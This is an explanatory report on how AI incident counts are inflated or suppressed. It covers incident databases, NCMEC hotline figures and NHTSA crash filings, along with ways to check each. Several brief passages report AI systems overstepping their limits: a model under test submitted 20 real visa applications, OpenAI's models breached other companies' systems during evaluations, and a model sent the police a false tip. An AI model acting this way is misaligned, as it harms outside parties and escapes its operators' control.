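# Strategic Misreporting in AI Harm Statistics: How Incident Counts Are Inflated and Suppressed, and How to Test Them

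## What AI harm counts are and who supplies them

An AI harm count is a figure for how many times AI systems caused harm, or came close to causing it, in some period. Legislators cite these figures when they propose laws, and reporters use them in headlines. Nobody collects them in one place. They come from news archives, forms that companies must file with regulators, hotlines, lawsuits, surveys, company announcements and campaign groups. Many of the people who supply them would benefit from a larger or smaller number.

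Strategic misreporting means filing, withholding or shaping reports in order to change a count or avoid its consequences. It can inflate or suppress a count, and both can happen to the same figure at once. It is easy to suspect where it is absent, because a count can be badly wrong without anyone intending it.

### Incidents, reports and rates

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or allegedly did. A hazard, which some databases call an issue, is a danger involving an AI system that has not yet led to a harmful event. A report is one document describing an incident. If police arrest the wrong man after a faulty face match, nine newspapers each publish one article about the arrest, and the man's lawyer files a lawsuit, there are ten reports of one incident. In this example, the police force is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and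 the firm that built the software is the developer, or provider.

Sources define an AI incident differently. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for a public archive of incidents, counts near harms as incidents. One example is a bank employee stopping a victim from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm. It classes an event that could plausibly have led to harm as a hazard. The same foiled scam could therefore count as an incident in the database but not in the OECD's monitor. According to the guide, the database holds allegations, which its editors do not adjudicate.

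An AI harm count is the number of entries on a list. It differs from the number of real incidents partly because some incidents never reach the list. The share that do is the recording rate. The count can also include false entries, which are made up, repeat an event already listed, blame AI for something it did not do, or stretch the list's own definition. Inflation is anything that pushes a count above the number of distinct real incidents it claims to cover. Suppression is anything that keeps a real incident off the list or removes the details that would identify it. The two can offset each other, so a plausible total does not prove that the list is accurate.

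A count also differs from a rate, which measures harm relative to exposure, meaning how much people use a system and so how often it could have hurt someone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects crash reports on vehicles with driving automation. The agency points out in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies need not say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more reported crashes may simply have driven many more miles.

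*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the filings for July 2026, four of them fatal. This is a record for the list, but the filings omit the miles driven with the systems switched on, so they can't show whether the systems became more dangerous. Partly for this reason, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. Without the mileage, a rising total can mean more harm per mile, more miles, a higher recording rate or more false entries.

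### The main kinds of count

News-based databases reach the public most often. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who review submissions drawn largely from the press. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the editors recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor instead uses language models to sort about a thousand AI-related news events a day. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, largely because it takes in far more news in more languages.

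Unlike databases, which depend on press interest, mandatory filings are required by law. Under NHTSA's order, named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes if the automation was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, found 1,493 distinct crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a high-automation system was engaged, but warned that the presentation contained no safety claims. Companies must file whether or not they have verified or agree with the information, so even compulsory records contain unverified claims.

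Hotlines count the tips they receive, and the largest example concerns child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes such tips to the police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 1.5 million of that year's 21.3 million reports had some link to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023.

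Company disclosures are mostly voluntary. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice form, found the real one on a State Department website, and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report after such events (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Counts based on these disclosures also depend on who looks for incidents. After OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation in the summer of 2026, developers soon found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

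Campaigners and journalists also compile their own tallies. Lambert's Tesla figure, for example, is built on the regulator's filings and so has the same gaps. Firms with something to sell run surveys, which count respondents rather than events. In a survey that Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Among those reporting incidents, half had three to five, up from 30% a year before. A headline could accurately describe these results as either no change or a sharp rise.

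### How a count reaches a policymaker

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes how engineers and insurers can use incident data, but much of the work behind the best-known counts is meant for governments. The OECD says its monitor gives policymakers "an evidence base to create policies for safer AI", but warns on its methodology page that it does not verify the news items it collects. On its *AI Incidents* page, the OECD acknowledges that incidents in the media are probably a small subset of the total, yet in the same sentence it reports "an exponential increase in AI incidents", when the increase was in that subset. The OECD's later study, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), more carefully tracks each theme's share of coverage.

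Several sources republish the same incident count. The AI Index takes its main series from the AI Incident Database. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) takes the series from the AI Index, for 2012 to 2025, and notes that undercounting is likely. A United Nations University (UNU) page reports that documented incidents "rose sharply", from 233 to 362. The rise in all three sources comes from one count, so they don't independently confirm it. The MIT incident tracker, which sorts incidents by type and severity of harm, also uses the database's reports. The 2025 figure will probably change, because editors keep adding entries for past years.

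Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that the rise partly reflects closer media attention to AI. Drug safety specialists use the term "stimulated reporting" for a rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings or lawsuits rather than by more harm. Atherton also thinks that media coverage worldwide captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. The total may therefore be far too low while also growing faster than the harm itself.

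The hotline figures show how a count can be misinterpreted by the time it reaches lawmakers. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, *The New York Times* reported that the CyberTipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Companies had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on the hotline's form for all of these reports, but for different reasons. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated abuse material was proliferating.

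Six months later, a Bloomberg investigation found that Amazon's reports came from scanning the data it collected to train AI models and matching files against a database of known images of real victims (reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. From this, Pfefferkorn calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the half-year's "Generative AI" reports involved no AI-made abuse imagery. The Senate bill was about keeping child sex abuse material out of AI models, so Amazon's reports were relevant to it, though not in the way the press release implied.

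NCMEC has since broken down the 1.5 million reports from 2025. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, and about 182,000 of the rest involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated or AI-altered material. The box on the form therefore overstated the amount of AI-made material. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* also shows that companies' labels on individual files missed most of it. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the hotline's own staff identified more than 158,000.

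### What the suppliers stand to gain or lose

Here, an advocate is a person or group that seeks policy action on a harm and publishes or supplies figures about it. The table lists the incentives that could distort each supplier's figures. Most are inferred from the supplier's position, which shows a temptation to misreport but not that the supplier did so.

| Supplier | What a high number can bring | What a low number can bring |
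|---|---|---|
| Deployers and developers | Proof of diligence; protection against the charge of missing something | Fewer lawsuits and investigations, better sales |
| Campaigners and other advocates | Attention, donations, a stronger case for a law | Evidence that a law they fought for is working |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | Signs of a pattern the company should have noticed; more clients | Very little |
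| Security vendors | Demand for their products | Evidence that the products work |
| Journalists | A bigger story | A story debunking somebody else's number |
| Regulators and hotlines | A case for money and powers | An appearance of success; less pressure to act |
| Victims | Recognition, and a better chance of redress | Privacy, and no need to relive the event |

The pressure on companies to stay quiet is the best documented. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Disclosure can also hurt a company immediately. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised it for the delay. Staying silent would have avoided that criticism, at least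 for a while. Advocates push for more disclosure. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports complains that the latest version of the crash order drops some reporting and does little about companies that under-report.

But the suppliers' roles are a poor guide to their behaviour. Amazon seems to have every reason to want a low count, but it supplied most of the reports in the hotline's largest AI-related total. A spokesperson said that Amazon used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning" to avoid missing something, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The hotline receives money from government and industry. Amazon is one of its funders and holds a corporate seat on its board, yet a senior NCMEC official publicly called Amazon's reports unusable.

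Victims often do not report their cases. The CyberTipline received about 5,700 reports directly from victims in 2025. Machine-generated filings by companies make any share of the total look tiny, so the better comparison is with Take It Down, an NCMEC service that lets people anonymously request the removal of explicit images of themselves from before they turned 18. It received more than 130,000 submissions that year. The two services do different things, and some people who used Take It Down may not have suffered a crime that the CyberTipline covers. Still, the gap suggests that many people want the image removed far more than they want to file a report.

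### Bias, caution and deceit

Honest bias is unintentional error. Atherton and McGregor warn their own editors against accepting a weak allegation because it fits what they already believe about a company, and against over-representing easy-to-find incidents in English. Differences in data collection can also cause honest bias. NHTSA says a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically may file more reports than a rival that learns of crashes only from customer complaints. This can happen without either firm trying to influence the count.

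In defensive over-reporting, the reporter chooses to file doubtful cases because missing a real one would have worse consequences than sending a false one, not because they want to change the count. For example, US law requires online companies to report suspected child abuse material that they become aware of, which gives them good reason to filter loosely and let others sort the results. In deliberate misreporting, the reporter knows that filing or withholding a report will mislead, and does so to change the count or avoid its consequences.

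All of these can produce the same spike or gap in the data, so evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere. An internal message in which staff weigh the effect on the total would be strong evidence. So would a change in reporting practice just before a hearing or a contract, with no change in the underlying events, or a habit of filing cases that help and dropping similar ones that do not. Giving different figures to different audiences is also evidence of motive, as is continuing a practice after learning that it misleads people. An interest in the outcome is a reason to look for such evidence, but neither that interest nor a convenient mistake proves deliberate misreporting on its own.

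Amazon knew its threshold was loose, but NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before the story broke. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned the hotline in 2024 that its reports would lack actionable detail. NCMEC then saw significant improvements in Amazon's reports early in 2026, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that the detail did not exist. Still, Amazon had little apparent reason to inflate the figure, since the misreading made its AI products look like a major source of abuse imagery. Defensive over-reporting and poor communication fit the facts better than strategic misreporting does.

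The evidence about NCMEC's motives is similarly mixed. NCMEC had known since at least early 2025 that companies interpreted the AI checkbox differently, yet it reported an "alarming increase" without a breakdown. A suspicious reader could attribute this to an interest in large numbers. However, Amazon's reports did not even include the file in question, and NCMEC later published the breakdown that reduced its own headline figure.

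GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the breach fell below California's mandatory reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. A count of California's mandatory reports would therefore omit the breach even if no one hid it. Evidence of deliberate suppression would have to show that the company knew of the incident, that the rule covered it, and that the company didn't report it because it feared the consequences.

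## Checking how an incident database counts

A database's editorial rules, like a legal reporting threshold, can keep an event out of a count. Anyone who plans to cite a database can first check what qualifies as an incident, who sends in reports, which reports share an entry, which date an entry gets, and what changes later. Researchers who study AI incidents in bulk usually draw on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC).

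### What qualifies

Atherton and McGregor, who revised the AI Incident Database's editorial guide in October 2026, set five tests for a new entry. The source must describe a specific event. An AI system must be identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown. The system must have helped cause the harm. Someone or something must have been harmed or come credibly close to it. At least one source must support the essential facts.

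For the causal test, editors ask whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company gathers staff data for an AI project and leaks it through lax access controls, editors exclude the event because the AI did not cause the leak. The AI need not be the only cause, or be faulty. Fraud committed with a cloned voice qualifies even if the cloning tool worked as designed.

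The harm test excludes many things that people would call AI failures. A legal citation invented by a chatbot counts once a lawyer files it in court, but normally not while it is in a private draft. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, editors record a near harm, but they usually don't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because its own safeguard worked. An outage counts only if it has serious consequences, however many users complain. Editors normally classify forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and studies of general patterns as "issues" or leave them out.

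Editors do not adjudicate allegations, so they put "allegedly" or "reportedly" in the title until a court or regulator makes a finding, which they then state directly. Totals do not show this distinction, because a disputed lawsuit and a proven violation each add one. A user who needs the number of established harms has to check each entry's title and sources.

The OECD's automated monitor gets its articles from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. For example, an event first labeled an incident is relabeled a hazard if the models classify two of its three articles as hazards. The OECD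 lists no human review of individual entries.

This process lets in material that the AI Incident Database would normally exclude. In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the hazards dated December 1, 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could crash asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The incidents for that day include the loss of US farmland to data centres, which is a broad trend.

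The monitor's headline total, about 19,500 in early December, combines incidents and hazards. Earlier in 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Calling all 14,530 "AI incidents" would have overstated the number of incidents by 58%.

AIAAIC has human editors and a wider remit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which compares the databases, describes AIAAIC as counting incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Some AIAAIC entries may therefore involve no AI in the narrow sense, or record a dispute without a distinct harmful event.

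### Who sends in the reports

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors, who had sent in 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues checked. Of these, 123 named people had sent 4,932, an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had sent the other 934. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, though some set up keyword alerts or search foreign-language news with translation tools.

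The count therefore depends partly on how much time a fairly small group of people has. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributed a dip in the database's reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents. If so, a trend line that starts in 2022 would exaggerate the later rise.

Press interest also affects what contributors send. In a roundup of early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledged that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in the news. Users can check for this kind of influence through the database's *Apps and Summaries* page, which links to a ranking of the top submitters, a day-by-day calendar of submissions, a chart of source publications and a list of reports that may have problems. If a category's count jumps in one month, these pages can show whether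 a single contributor or outlet was behind it.

Which incidents enter the OECD's monitor depends on which outlets Event Registry covers and which articles it gives AI-related tags. People cannot yet submit reports, although the OECD is developing a way for them to do so. The number of entries also grows with the volume of AI news. The OECD notes beside its chart that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

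These differences in intake can largely determine the results of a study that combines the databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates, so the smaller databases may hold more such cases than these figures suggest. Even so, most of the study's incidents come from one automated news feed.

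### Which reports share an entry

The copy of the AI Incident Database that Mengesha and colleagues analysed held 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports, nearly five per incident. When a later article, lawsuit, recall or regulator's notice is about an event already in the database, editors add it to the existing entry.

A repeat of an earlier failure, involving the same system and a similar cause and harm, is a "variant" of the earlier incident. Editors can still give it a separate entry if merging would hide a different place, actor or institutional response. They can also keep one entry for a disinformation campaign and another for a single fake video within it, if the video has its own date, victim or consequence. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link such entries, and not to create one for every post. Both entries are legitimate, but a simple total counts the video twice, so anyone who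 needs the number of distinct events has to follow the links.

Some harms have no natural unit for counting. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. Chatbots pose the same problem, because even a low error rate across millions of users produces thousands of nearly identical failures. Two careful editors could give very different totals for the same harm.

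The OECD's monitor merges reports automatically, but it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A further step compares each new event with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether to combine any of them. Mengesha and colleagues think the four-day limit probably has a real effect on the count, because articles about one incident can appear months or years apart.

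In its entries for December 1, 2026, the software listed an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks twice, once on its own and once combined with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. That day, the monitor also listed New Mexico's lawsuit over sexual images made by the chatbot Grok as an incident. The AI Incident Database would add the lawsuit to its entry for the images, if it had one.

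### Which date an entry gets

Editors of the AI Incident Database try to use the date of the harmful event, or the date it first occurred if the harm is continuing. If they can't establish that date, they use, in order of preference, the date of a lawsuit or investigation, the date of the first public report, or the publication date of their main source.

The monitor's dates follow news coverage more closely. On December 1, 2026, it listed the exposure of personal data in South Korean parole records, although the data had been online for more than a year. AIAAIC gives only the year of an incident, according to Jiao and colleagues and *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), which compares the databases' fields.

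Suppose a hiring system starts to discriminate in 2022 and a journalist exposes it in 2026. The AI Incident Database would add one incident to 2022, while the OECD's monitor would probably add one to 2026. Late reports like this are one reason the AI Incident Database's totals for recent years keep rising. Its reporting-lag chart shows the gap between each incident and its first report. Because of this lag, Mengesha and colleagues' software excludes the latest three months by default.

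The date a harm began is often unknown. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied 1,901 incidents from a merged set of 9,001 drawn from all three databases. They found a start date for 1,036 and had to use the date under which a database had listed the incident for the other 865. Their findings held with either kind of date, but a month-by-month trend would be more sensitive to the choice.

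### What changes later

A published count can change without any new harm. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, the AI Incident Database's editors may reclassify the entry or remove it. They also merge duplicate names for the same company, which can suddenly raise that company's total. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they accessed the data.

The rules also change. According to the AI Incident Database, it accepts or rejects reports under "a growing rule set". The October 2026 guide made explicit that a campaign and one of its events can both have entries, but it did not require editors to update all older entries to the new standards. A long series may therefore contain entries made under different rules.

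The OECD's data has a sharper break in November 2024, when it switched from older machine-learning methods to language models for identifying incidents. It is now relabelling the earlier entries with language models, so past totals may still change. The OECD's description of the monitor also gives two figures for its current output, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. A user should count the entries for the period in question and keep a copy of them.

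### What never reaches a database

These checks concern entries that exist. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to become one.

| Filter | What has to happen | Harms likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | Slow or diffuse harm, such as slightly worse credit terms for a whole district |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's role | Biased decisions that look like ordinary official or commercial ones |
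| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | Harm in unregulated fields where no institution keeps files |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Private or embarrassing harm; cases under secrecy agreements; some terrorism cases |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Stories in local outlets or less widely covered languages |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Harm visible only as a pattern, with no specific event |

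Losses at each filter multiply, so a modest difference in pass rates can produce a large difference in coverage. Suppose one type of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and another has a 60% chance. About 53% of the first type would reach the database, compared with about 5% of the second.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to enter a database are sudden and dramatic, clearly involve AI, and have English-speaking victims with the means to be heard. A fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates is one example. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country is at the other extreme. No single claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

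A few studies have measured the disclosure filter. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Allmendinger and colleagues matched their 1,901 incidents to US securities filings and found that the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2%. Many of these incidents probably did not meet the legal test for disclosure, so the low figure is not evidence of concealment.

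### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on a type of harm that mostly happens in private. They first defined what to count, using a template they call SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The subjects were conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity was a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event was a chatbot encouraging self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failing to discourage them. The timeframe was a calendar year, and the study compared 2024 with 2025.

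A language model then read each entry in the AI Incident Database, decided whether it matched the question and estimated how many instances of harm it covered. The estimate matters because one entry can describe a single death or thousands of conversations. For the OECD's monitor, the researchers downloaded entries in batches, searched them with a language model and inspected the matches by hand.

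| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: instances of harm, by the model's estimate | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

Six of the AI Incident Database's 12 matches for 2025 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three others reported safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful replies. The last three were composites, which describe a pattern rather than a single event, and two of these produced nearly all of the five- and six-figure estimate. One was based on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other on OpenAI's figure for users who show signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI's figure should not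 count towards the risk event because it measures how many users were in distress, not how many received a harmful reply.

On a plain reading of the October 2026 guide, the three tests and three composites would not normally count as incidents, because they do not describe specific events outside a test. The guide came out after the study, and editors may make exceptions. Older copies of the database probably contain entries like these.

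Most of the matches in the OECD's monitor were reports of actual self-harm, the lawsuits that followed, or general stories about how chatbots respond to people in distress. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, the 77 entries came down to three cases involving four instances of harm. For 2025, the monitor started with more than six times as many matches as the AI Incident Database but ended with half as many individual cases. The monitor's change of method in late 2024 may also have contributed to its jump from 8 to 77 entries.

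After cleaning, both databases show a threefold rise, but from a base of one or two cases. One more case in the monitor's 2024 count would have halved its growth. The researchers designed their software not to declare a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024. They still described the counts as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

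An advocate could truthfully say that matching entries in the OECD's monitor had risen almost tenfold, and would be tempted to. The team also interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk, and those from civil society groups said that evidence of rising harm would make their case to decision-makers much more persuasive.

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a floor that true harm can't fall below. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That is plausible for most kinds of harm, but not guaranteed for any particular count. Here, the supposed floor of 10,014 comes mainly from entries that do not list instances of the harm in question. The six individual cases are a safer floor, although even they are partly allegations.

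### Adjusting for use

A minimum count of six is a poor guide to the total for a harm that could occur in any of millions of private conversations, so the researchers estimated the total separately. Their method has four tiers, with direct measurement first, followed by estimates from partial sources, expert judgement and abstention. The analyst should abstain if experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. No direct measurement existed for self-harm conversations, so the researchers built an estimate from partial sources.

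They started with exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of chatbot web traffic and the proportion of its users in the US. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to every chatbot gives about 365,000 such conversations a week by the end of 2025. The yearly totals were about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

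To estimate harm, they multiplied the number of conversations by the share of replies that OpenAI classed as undesired when it tested its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By this estimate, harm rose about 1.7 times while use rose about 3 times, so harm per conversation fell to a little over half its 2024 level.

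The fall in estimated harm per conversation depends almost entirely on what OpenAI published about itself. The estimate of harm is *C* × *q*, where *C* is the number of conversations and *q* is the share with an undesired reply, and the estimate of exposure is *C*. Dividing harm by exposure leaves *q*, so the figures for users, web traffic and the US share affect only how much weight each month gets. In 2024 *q* is 60% by assumption, and in 2025 it averages about 33%. The calculation takes OpenAI's reported improvement and applies it to every other chatbot.

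OpenAI may well have improved its models, but it had a commercial interest in saying so, and Mengesha and colleagues had no independent measurement to compare with its figures. They also note that OpenAI published some of the results only as graphs or relative changes, and gave none for models before GPT-4o. They add that models can behave worse in long conversations, that users can choose a model other than the default, and that Google had published no equivalent data for Gemini. Character-based chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may also behave differently, and most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers.

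The yearly totals show only an increase, so they also hide a reversal. On the study's own assumptions, the number of harmful conversations would have climbed until July 2025 and then dropped steeply, because the assumed rate of undesired replies fell by two-thirds in August. The authors acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

They sort trends into four categories according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are growing:

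- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising, and use is rising or flat.
- **Mitigating:** use is rising, but harm per use is falling or flat. Total harm can still grow.
- **Concentrating:** use is falling, but harm per use is rising or flat.
- **Receding:** harm per use is falling, and use is falling or flat.

A trend is unclassifiable if the evidence can't establish its direction. The researchers classified the self-harm case as mitigating. To express their uncertainty, they assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each result. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

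With these inputs, harm per use falls in roughly 82% of draws and rises in roughly 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first, treats the resulting 68% as classifiable and labels the other 31.6% unclassifiable, so the 31.6% is not the share of draws that showed no trend. The method also draws the harm and exposure figures independently, even though the researchers had calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would affect both figures and largely cancel out, but an error in OpenAI's rate of undesired replies would not. The weights therefore do not isolate the assumption that matters most.

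Exposure adjustment is more informative when the data on harm and use come from different sources. For self-driving vehicles, NHTSA's records showed 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The analysis assigned a weight of 91% to the mitigating category. However, the mileage data came largely from an industry association and from Waymo, the biggest operator, and the 2025 mileage figure required extrapolation.

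The method mostly produced no answer for deliberate harm, because attackers do not report their attempts. In a case about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, recorded breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers suspected that the fall reflected noise and a change in which organisations had contributed data, and declined to classify the trend.

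They also abstained on investment scams that use deepfakes. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024, with an estimated 13 to 1,101 victims, and 21 for 2025, with an estimated 23 to 970,166. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about 48,000 investment fraud complaints of all kinds in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. The researchers thought scam attempts were probably growing faster than losses, but had no reliable count of attempts.

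## Looking for incidents that deployers left out

Deployers and developers often know about a harm before journalists or regulators do, and they can keep it out of a count in several ways. They can fail to look for harms, class the event as too minor to report, report it late, withhold details, settle confidentially with the victim or give a false account. Some of these are legal and most can happen by accident, so the company's explanation matters as much as the gap in the record.

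The richest evidence comes from the crash reports that NHTSA orders companies to submit. The carmaker that built the driving system usually files the report, because the order does not apply to private drivers.

### What the crash order requires

NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 and replaced it that August with the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed but require the driver to stay fully engaged.

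The duty to report begins when the company has notice of a crash. The current version of the rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines notice as information from any source in any form, including vehicle data, media reports, complaints and lawsuits. Under the 2021 rules, according to the law firm Buchalter's summary, *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), companies had one calendar day after receiving notice to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update. They also had to file every month, even with nothing to report.

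Other definitions rule out some obvious excuses for not reporting a crash. Because of the 30-second window, a carmaker can't avoid the duty on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact. A driver's attempt to turn the system on counts as use, even if the car rejected it. A vehicle can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. The duty applies regardless of fault. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

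### Not looking

A company doesn't have to report a crash it never learns about. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* summarises what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found about two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

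Ford did collect data from its cars to evaluate the system. According to the explanation the NTSB recorded, these programmes were "never intended to serve L2 SGO requirements" (the Level 2 part of the order), and Ford had not designed them to transmit crash data. This is not evidence that Ford limited its data collection to avoid reporting. But the order gave Ford no reason to collect more, and a company that does collect more ends up with a longer public list of crashes.

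Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert thinks Tesla's systems probably also cover more miles than any rival's. Tesla's share must partly reflect mileage and partly its ability to detect crashes remotely, but the filings do not separate the two.

The severity of a crash can also go unreported because the carmaker doesn't know it. A carmaker may learn from the vehicle that an air bag went off without learning whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA requires the company to update its report if it receives new information, but not to seek that information. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require manufacturers that have the technical ability to monitor their vehicles to identify crashes as well as report them.

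Each crash report has a field for how the company found out about the crash. A carmaker whose reports come almost entirely from complaints, lawsuits and news stories is probably missing crashes that led to none of these.

### Classing an event below the threshold

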